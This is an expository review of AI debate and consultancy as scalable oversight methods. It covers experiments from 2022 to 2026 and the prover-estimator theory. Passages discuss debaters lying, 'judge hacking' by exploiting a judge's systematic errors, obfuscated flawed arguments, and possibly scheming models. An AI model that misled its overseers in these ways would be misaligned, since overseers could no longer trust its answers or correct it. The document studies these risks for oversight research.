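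The researchers see the same trend in the table, where replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. But neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result, and two kinds of debater are not enough to establish a trend. GPT-4 was also bad at the task in ways that had little to do with debate. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and it often repeated itself. It was especially unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. OpenAI had trained it to be honest and helpful, and the researchers say that better prompts might have made it more persuasive.

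GPT-4's performance supports the explanation that models were still too weak to debate each other, but weak models can't explain why debates between humans started late.

### Why the result changed

The 2022 and 2023 studies compared different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with two opposing experts than with one. In the single-expert setup, called consultancy, all the evidence came from one side, and nobody had a reason to show the judge the passage that refuted it.

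An opponent may therefore help mainly by choosing evidence. The help did not come from showing more of it, since consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story and debaters only 3.5%. Showing some judges only the quotations from both sides would have revealed how much the arguments contributed, but none of the four conditions in 2023 did this.

Other changes could also have raised accuracy. Judges in 2023 could ask questions and no longer had a limit of 90 seconds or five minutes. The debaters had practised competitive debating. The questions also had to meet a stricter standard, because all the careful readers had to agree on the answer and say that it depended on more than a sentence or two. Because these changes were made together, the two sets of results don't show which of them mattered. Most later experiments kept the story hidden, including the one in which Khan and colleagues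 (2024) had people judge debates between models.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues had worried that people judging debates might just keep their existing beliefs. Debates about stories can't test this, because nobody has prior opinions about a character like Syme. In 91% of the 2023 sessions, the judge's initial confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55%.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, and recruited judges with differing beliefs about the pandemic. The judges saw either a debate between AI systems or a consultancy. The researchers concluded that debate helps people assess controversial claims. In another part of the study, language models judged claims about COVID-19 and the climate.

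*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological developments, chosen so that people would have weaker opinions about them. They included supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Participants first said which of two general statements was true, for example that someone had built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound or that no one had. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Each person judged one debate.

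Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. Neither had a text hidden from the judge or could show the judge verified quotations, so the gap in knowledge was between what the model knew and what a member of the public knew. The dishonest debater also had to keep to the false general statement. In one debate, it argued that the United States could not have banned supersonic airliners in the 1970s because no working one existed, while the honest debater described Concorde, a working supersonic airliner of that decade.

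### Checking the 2026 figures

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, though the groups in their results add up to 493. They dropped people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others at random to balance the groups. The p-values below are adjusted upward to correct for the number of tests.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Corrected p |
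|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The paper's main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But this group started below chance, which left more room to improve. The 95% confidence interval for its final accuracy is roughly 47% to 67%, so even after the debate it was not clearly more accurate than a coin toss.

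The discussion experiments provide better evidence, because everyone in them also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone. Of the 324 people in these experiments and the first group, 58 corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The combined results make it much more certain that the debates helped, but they put the gain at ten percentage points instead of 16.

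Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, because the change was significant only for debate, but this doesn't test the difference between the two. A rough calculation with all 324 people puts debate's gain about 13 points above consultancy's, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 28. Debate probably did better, but the consultancy group, with 80 people, was too small to be sure.

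Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. This matters outside training too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

The paper's weakest claim is that the benefit of a debate "transfers across related subtopics". For example, someone who learns from the debate about airliners that supersonic aircraft exist should also do better on a question about a crash in 2000. People scored 58.4% on such questions, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction, about 0.14 before), though the experiment was too small to rule transfer out. Carro and colleagues also note that people did about as well on the new question as others did on the question debated, but the 95% confidence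 interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the loss could still be large.

The highest human accuracy, 65.3%, came from voting weighted by confidence. The researchers calculated this afterwards by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have decided. Simple majority voting gave 62.5%, or two fewer correct groups. Combining independent verdicts looks promising, but it should be tested on new participants.

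The results on prejudice are mildly encouraging. Among the 45 people in the first group who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among the 47 who started with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant by itself after the correction. Debate seems to have swayed people who started with the wrong belief, but most of them still gave the wrong answer.

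### Language models in the judge's seat

Carro and colleagues also had eight language models judge the debates. The title's claim that weaker models don't correct their judgments is too sweeping, because the results depended heavily on the model.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
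| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could improve their accuracy only a little and might reduce it. The smaller models were strongly affected by the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Much of the smaller models' decline therefore reflects a bias toward the argument they read first. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a consultant, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

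To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also gave half of the model judges a true general statement to believe and the other half a false one. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. The other three large models barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that did not change its mind may have been following the first instruction.

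Panels of three or seven models were no more reliable, and increasing the number of judges from three to seven brought no significant gain. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In three-judge panels of copies, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, against 8% of those in the majority, and minority judges who were right were no more likely to keep their answer. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of mistaken minority judges changed their answer, against 11.1% of correct ones. Judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

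Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why debates about hidden stories have produced clearer results than debates about facts a model has already learned. It could also explain why people gained more than most models, although people differ from models in many other ways.

### Assigned sides

In all of the debates above, the experimenters knew the right answer, so they could measure the judges' accuracy, and they told each debater which side to defend. In the 2018 proposal, debaters instead choose their own answers, and training changes how they argue based on who wins.

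An accuracy of 84% is an estimate of how often the honest side would win if training began with debaters like these students. If the judges' errors in the other 16% of debates were random, training would still reward honesty on average. If the errors followed a pattern, a model could learn to win by judge hacking, which means exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of being right. At least some of the errors in 2023 did follow a pattern. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

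Michael and colleagues acknowledge that strong dishonest strategies may exist that their debaters never found or gave up on too early. They think it may take training capable AI debaters to reveal them. Carro and colleagues make a similar point about their own debates, in which the model had not been trained to win debates and defended statements the researchers had written. Student debaters paid by the hour had little reason to spend weeks looking for a judge's blind spots, but training would reward a model every time it found one.

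## Model debaters and weaker model judges, 2023 to 2026

To win honestly, a debater has to find and explain the flaws in its opponent's answer. OpenAI tested this skill in isolation in 2022 by training models to criticise summaries, before they could debate well.

### Models as critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One summary described a quiet king in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

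The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. With the model's critiques, people listed about 50% more flaws than alone. People might have accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers also had writers plant a subtle flaw in some summaries and record it. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but people also found a greater number of serious ones.

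Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the weakest models. But larger models also became better critics, improving fast enough to criticise their own flawed summaries more often than small models could criticise theirs. Debate needs critics to improve along with the models they criticise, because a more capable liar will face an equally capable opponent. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect the trend to continue. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and they did not know whether it would hold with reinforcement learning.

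They also found that models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to state the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger. In a debate, this would leave the debater unable to show the judge why an argument is wrong, as happened to Barnes in her debate about the two pipes.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Human reviewers working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

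### Debates about a hidden story

When Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a debater in 2023, their judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. But Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a clear benefit from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

The experiment used the hardest and least ambiguous QuALITY questions, and the judge could not see the story. Two copies of a model defended opposite answers for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant could write twice as much, so the judge read about the same amount either way. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

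The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model that had not read the story chose the one most likely to convince a judge. The researchers used this selection instead of training the debaters to win, and it gives a rough idea of what training for persuasiveness might do.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
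|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Not tested |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The 60% figure comes from a separate test with 24 questions, so the improvement over it is approximate. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant whether judges only read a transcript (p = 0.001) or could ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges more accurate in debate.

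These judges were also better calibrated than the judges of 2023, who were overconfident. In the debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in about 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Combining the verdicts of up to six people on the same question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

Khan and colleagues then compared 20 versions of the debaters, using different models and different ways of choosing arguments. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness helped the honest side more, because the best argument for a true answer was harder to beat than the best argument for a false one. With consultants, accuracy fell as they became more persuasive, because no opponent presented the better argument when a consultant was wrong.

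The 2018 proposal depends on this pattern, but the models may have been unusually bad at lying. RLHF had already trained them to be honest, and some conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. A debater that believed a false answer would not have this disadvantage when defending it.

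### Finding evidence and checking reasoning

In a further test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, which showed that the benefit came from the quotations. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people in 2022, when arguments added nothing to a good set of quotations. The human judges in Khan's study also relied on quotations. When they chose the wrong answer after a debate, the honest debater had used poor evidence in 67% of cases, often missing a quotation that would have settled the question.

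In these experiments, debate mostly helped the judge by retrieving evidence, which differs from helping a judge check reasoning. Suppose the councillor has the whole dam report in front of her, and an engineer says the calculation on page 140 uses the wrong strength for wet clay. She already has the evidence, so the debate helps only if she can follow the objection and work out whether it is right. The 2018 theory was about helping a judge check reasoning, since its judge can see the whole question and lacks only the time to work through it.

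Khan and colleagues had already tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge, and it had mostly failed. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, it was usually less accurate than when it answered directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to get models to repeat common falsehoods. Claude 2, a weaker judge, answered questions from the MMLU exam no more accurately after reading a debate between GPT-4 debaters than it did alone. The researchers suspected that weak judges could not evaluate the arguments well enough, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

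A few months later, Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, a text was hidden from the judge. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, with nothing hidden. One of the logic questions gives a list of facts and rules, including that Fae is a cat, and asks whether Fae is herbivorous. The judge has all the information it needs and only has to recognise which of two chains of reasoning is valid.

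Kenton and colleagues used copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, which earlier work had shown only for QuALITY. The researchers also compared debate with the simpler method of letting the judge answer alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
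|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The middle two judges are the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no knowledge that it lacked. Even for the middle two, debate helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. In tasks that hid a text from the judge, every judge did best when the researchers showed it the text instead.

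Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge did not use the objection. The other 12 debates were on TruthfulQA, and six of those mistakes came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

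Judges were also no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one, and selecting the most persuasive of four arguments made no clear difference. Stronger debaters helped a little, mainly when the text was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggested that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, so extra training for the judge might change the result. Khan and colleagues had some evidence for this. A GPT-3.5 judge became more accurate after they trained it on debates between people, but only when it learned to give the verdict without imitating the human judge's reasoning.

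### Consultants who choose their side

Debate's lead over consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because consultancy with an assigned side is a weak baseline. Suppose a councillor always believes her engineer about whether a dam is safe. If he tosses a coin to decide which side to argue, she will be right half the time, however good he is. She would be right as often as he is if he said what he thought.

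Fabien Roger proposed a fairer version of consultancy in *Open consultancy* (2024). The consultant chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for being as convincing as possible. He argued that this could work even with a model that might be scheming against its supervisors. The hope is that a true answer is usually easier to make convincing, so a model trained to persuade will choose it.

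Khan objected that a non-expert judge will struggle to tell truth from lies without hearing from an opposing debater. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge would have to compare the two and choose one. Roger and Khan disagreed about whether the most convincing single argument tends to be true, which only an experiment with trained consultants could settle.

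Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy without such training. They selected existing sessions in which the consultant had been assigned the same answer the model gave when asked directly. The model had picked the right answer for 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images, so a judge who always agreed with it would score the same.

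The judges agreed with these consultants about as often when the consultants were wrong as when they were right. In open debate, where a second copy argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

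Debate can lose this comparison because an opponent may persuade the judge to reject right answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 84 are right. A judge who accepts them all makes 16 mistakes. If an opponent leads the judge to reject one right answer in ten, that adds about eight mistakes, so the judge must catch more than half of the wrong answers to break even. Improving overall accuracy through debate gets harder as the model gets better.

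Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for training, though, because a judge that accepts whatever answer the model gives will reward its existing mistakes and so reinforce them. Kenton and colleagues therefore cared more about whether the judge identified wrong answers, and open debate was clearly better on that measure. A developer who wanted one reliable answer now might still prefer the consultant.

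### When a critic helps

For two years, the best evidence suggested that debate gave little help to judges who had the same information as the debaters. In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found a larger benefit. It used newer models and harder problems, and compared debate with open consultancy.

In this version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it rejects. In open consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's solution and defence.

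They used 976 competitive programming problems, for which a set of tests decides whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a model has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which scores it separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. A judge that approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are right.

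| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |
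| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings and had no significant effect on the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure the safer estimate. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the gain did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

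In the three pairings that gained, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This matters for training because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. They measured the judge's ability by showing it the solution without further argument. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less often for themselves when a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts with a consultant, but in only 31% with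 a critic. It tended to report that the two sides disagreed without finding out who was right.

How well the models solved problems alone did not predict whether the judge benefited. The first Qwen debater scored 8.5 points higher than its judge and the gpt-oss debater scored 8.7 points higher than its judge, but only the Qwen judge benefited. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage was not enough either.

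The proposed condition fits these results, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis and note that they could not fully separate its effect from that of general ability, because the three pairings that gained were also the most capable. Whenever one part of the condition failed, the other did too, so the experiment can't show whether one failing alone would prevent a gain. The checking rates for the programming problems come from small samples of transcripts.

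In the pairings where debate helped, judges scored within three points of the critic, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly whether each solution was right. A separate judge would matter more if training had rewarded the critic for misleading the judge, but this experiment involved no training.

When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the opening statements, including the rebuttals, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Earlier studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues also found that extra rounds did not help model judges. In the 2018 theory, however, the extra rounds let a weak judge settle problems far beyond its own ability. An answer followed by one objection is closer to what Saunders and colleagues tested in 2022 than to the long debates in the theorem. Rebuttals might become useful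 after training, or on problems where the first objection is hard to check.

### As the gap in ability grows

Even if the critic must be better than the judge, a wider gap between them may not help. It gives a dishonest model more ways to mislead the judge and makes a good objection harder to follow.

Engels and three co-authors studied this trade-off by treating oversight as a game between players of different strength. They gave each model one Elo rating for general ability and another for its skill at a particular oversight game, then estimated how the second depends on the first. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 10 points in 11 games.

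The success rate of just under 52% mentioned earlier was their estimate for debate, using chains of overseers that span a 400-point gap. The rates for the other three games were much lower, at 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fall when the system at the top is stronger. Debate had the highest rate, but success means something different in each game. A method that fails almost half the time would also not be safe to rely on. The figures were calculated from fitted curves, so they depend on those curves holding for stronger models.

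The ARC-AGI-2 results are consistent with this. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight alone, but Flash only had to check a proposed rule against the grids, after a critic had pointed to a place where it might not fit. A general rating doesn't separate the ability to solve a problem from the ability to check a solution. On a question about soil mechanics, checking the objection could be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

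### How capable the models must be

Engels and his co-authors modeled skill at an oversight game as rising with general ability only between two levels. Below the lower level, an AI system is too weak to play the game properly, and above the upper one, more ability doesn't improve its play. A test with AI systems outside that range is poor evidence about the oversight method.

Weak debaters could explain several of the failures described here. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become able to criticise realistic work, so an earlier debate between models would probably have shown little more than that they were bad at debating. GPT-4 was still bad at quoting in 2023. Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan and colleagues then got models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". When Khan and colleagues used weaker debaters, GPT-3.5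 and Claude 2.1, human judges' accuracy in debate fell.

A debate about a hidden story needs debaters that can find the decisive passage and a judge that can understand it, and models had reached that level by early 2024. A debate with nothing hidden is more demanding, because the critic must notice errors that the judge would miss and the judge must be able to confirm them. As a judge, Gemma 7B could not confirm such errors, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from debates between copies of itself because they had no advantage over it. If Elasky and colleagues are right, suitable pairs of critic and judge existed by 2026, but a more capable debater alone would not have been enough.

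The problems must also be hard enough. Elasky and colleagues found that most otherwise suitable problem sets were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answers. As models improve, fewer problems will be hard for the judge and still have answers that people know, so waiting for better models can make testing harder as well as easier.

Weak models are therefore a good explanation for the lack of useful model debates before about 2022, and a plausible one for the poor results in 2024 from debates with nothing hidden. The second explanation is less certain because Elasky and colleagues derived their condition from the same five pairings it explains. Other researchers could test it by measuring, before any debate, how well the critic and the judge each recognise wrong answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If debate still failed with pairs that did well on both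 measures, weak models would no longer be a good explanation.

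## Changes to the theory of debate, 2023 to 2026

Slow progress in the theory of debate cannot be blamed on weak models. By 2020, obfuscated arguments had shown how much the 2018 theorem depended on debaters with unlimited computing power. The theorem also assumed a perfect judge, which was no more realistic. Yet in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues named only two main earlier works on designing debate protocols, the 2018 paper and one from 2023. Irving was an author of all three papers, which suggests that very few people were working on the problem.

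### Debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need far more computing power than the liar, as Bob did in the debate about primes. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) asked what debate can settle if both debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than either. They called this kind of debate doubly-efficient.

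They treat a task as a set of instructions that someone could follow step by step, sometimes asking a person for a judgment. For the councillor's dam, the instructions might be to read each inspection record, ask whether the crack in the photograph looks new, enter the answer in a formula, and so on for 10,000 steps. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate could be very simple:

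1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob does the same, and points to the first line where his result differs from hers.
3. The judge checks that line alone, asking a person if it involves a judgment.

An honest Bob can win without searching for a hidden flaw. Every line before the first disagreement matches his own, so he and Alice had the same information when they reached the line where they differ. If he followed the instructions correctly, her line is wrong. Finding it takes him about as much work as doing the task once. Under the theorem's assumptions, the judge can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

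Real people answer the same question differently on different days, so the full protocol uses probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reprints the protocol. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next result is a yes. She and Bob generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it with her probability to determine the result. Bob can stop the debate at any step and object to her probability. The judge then collects many fresh answers to that question, and Alice loses if her probability is too far from the fraction that are yes. If Bob never objects, the final result stands. When the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins at least two-thirds of the time, whatever Bob does.

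This works only if small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If every probability is off by at most δ, the chance of a yes at the end must change by at most Kδ, where K is a constant. The "constant number" of judgments depends on K and can be enormous. Even with K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Proofs often use larger constants than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer answers, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

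The more serious restriction is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that a careful person could check. The theorem is a rigorous version of a fix that a reader suggested to Barnes and Christiano in 2020, but it still covers only arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to making a programmer document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. A system that had learned to recognise a failing dam from thousands of others could use that knowledge only if it could turn it into written steps.

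*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the same setting but drops the opponent, and studies protocols in which a single prover has to convince the judge.

### The prover and the estimator

Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting a claim into parts and examining only one of them. Alice, the prover, now chooses that part, so Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and Alice then has to say where his probabilities are wrong and in which direction.

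1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws a yes or a no using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The computer draws one combination and works out what it implies for the main claim. Alice gains if this exposes an inconsistency in the direction she predicted, and loses if it goes the other way.
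4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the chosen subclaim, and the verdict replaces the computer's draw.

The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Let p be Bob's probability for a claim, and let v be 1 if the draw or the human verdict makes the claim true and 0 if either makes the claim false. Alice earns v − p if she said that p was too low, p − v if she said it was too high, and nothing if she said it was about right. The game multiplies this amount by a stake, which is 1 at the last level and shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level above it. The reward in step 1 is smaller by one more factor of ρ. Bob might gain by lying early in the debate, but the rising stakes are meant to ensure that the lie leads to a larger loss later.

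### The dam argument again

Suppose Alice argues that an unsafe dam is safe, using the earlier 100-step argument, which has one wrong step that neither debater can find. She makes only one split, and the designers have set ρ to 4, so the reward in step 1 is 1/16.

Bob puts the probability that the dam is safe at zero. He then says that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong and that it could equally be any of them. Each step has a 99% chance of being right, but the chance that all of them are right is zero, which agrees with his first answer. This is why he needs to give probabilities for combinations of steps. If he had treated the steps as independent, the chance that all were right would have been 37%, and Alice could have profited from the inconsistency.

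Alice now has to pick a step for the human judge. She says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is right, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, she would have won 99 debates in 100 with the same argument. If she had truthfully answered that the dam was unsafe, she would have earned 0.0625.

If Alice knew which step was wrong, she could pick it, say that 99% was too high, and gain 0.99 from a flaw she had planted. The theorem prevents this by giving Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice and letting him consult her strategy, so he can find any flaw that she can.

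### When a sound argument loses

If the dam is safe and all 100 steps are sound, a dishonest Bob can still give the same probabilities as before. Alice loses the 0.0625 she would have gained against an honest Bob. She recovers only 0.01 by showing that one step is certain instead of 99% likely, so Bob benefits from lying and a good argument fails.

The stability condition excludes such cases. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error in the main claim is at most ρε. In the 100-step chain, a 1% doubt about each step can change the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false, so ρ would have to be 100.

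Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that rests on a majority of scientific studies, and the dam example can be adapted to match. Suppose Alice argues that the dam is sound because more than half of 12 independent tests show it to be, and eight of them do. To deny her conclusion, Bob has to claim that at least two of those eight tests are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each test only a 75% chance of being right. Alice picks one, says his 75% is too low, and gains 0.25. Here ρ is 4, and Bob does better by being honest.

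| Alice's case | Bob's strategy | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, one wrong | Honest | 0 |
| 100 sound steps | Honest | 0.0625 |
| 100 sound steps | Claims that one is wrong | 0.01 |
| 12 tests, eight favourable | Honest | 0.0625 |
| 12 tests, eight favourable | Claims that two of the eight are wrong | 0.25 |

The designers could set ρ at 100 to protect the long chain, but the reward for a truthful answer would then fall to 1/10,000, and training would need very many debates to detect it. Splitting the chain into pairs over seven levels would not help either, because each split would have a ρ of 2 and these factors multiply to 2⁷, or 128.

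When stability fails, the protocol may wrongly reject an argument. An honest Bob can still beat a false claim, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. The loss of usefulness could still be large, because mathematics and much engineering consist of long chains of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

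The theorem has other strict conditions. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. Each split must have few parts, because the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. For the 12 tests, that factor is about 69 billion. Both stability and Alice's ability to answer must hold for almost every question. With one split and ρ = 4, guaranteeing that Alice is right more than 90% of the time requires each condition to hold for 99.875% of questions.

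The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting it against the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run", since nobody has those answers, so Bob would have to be trained some other way. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

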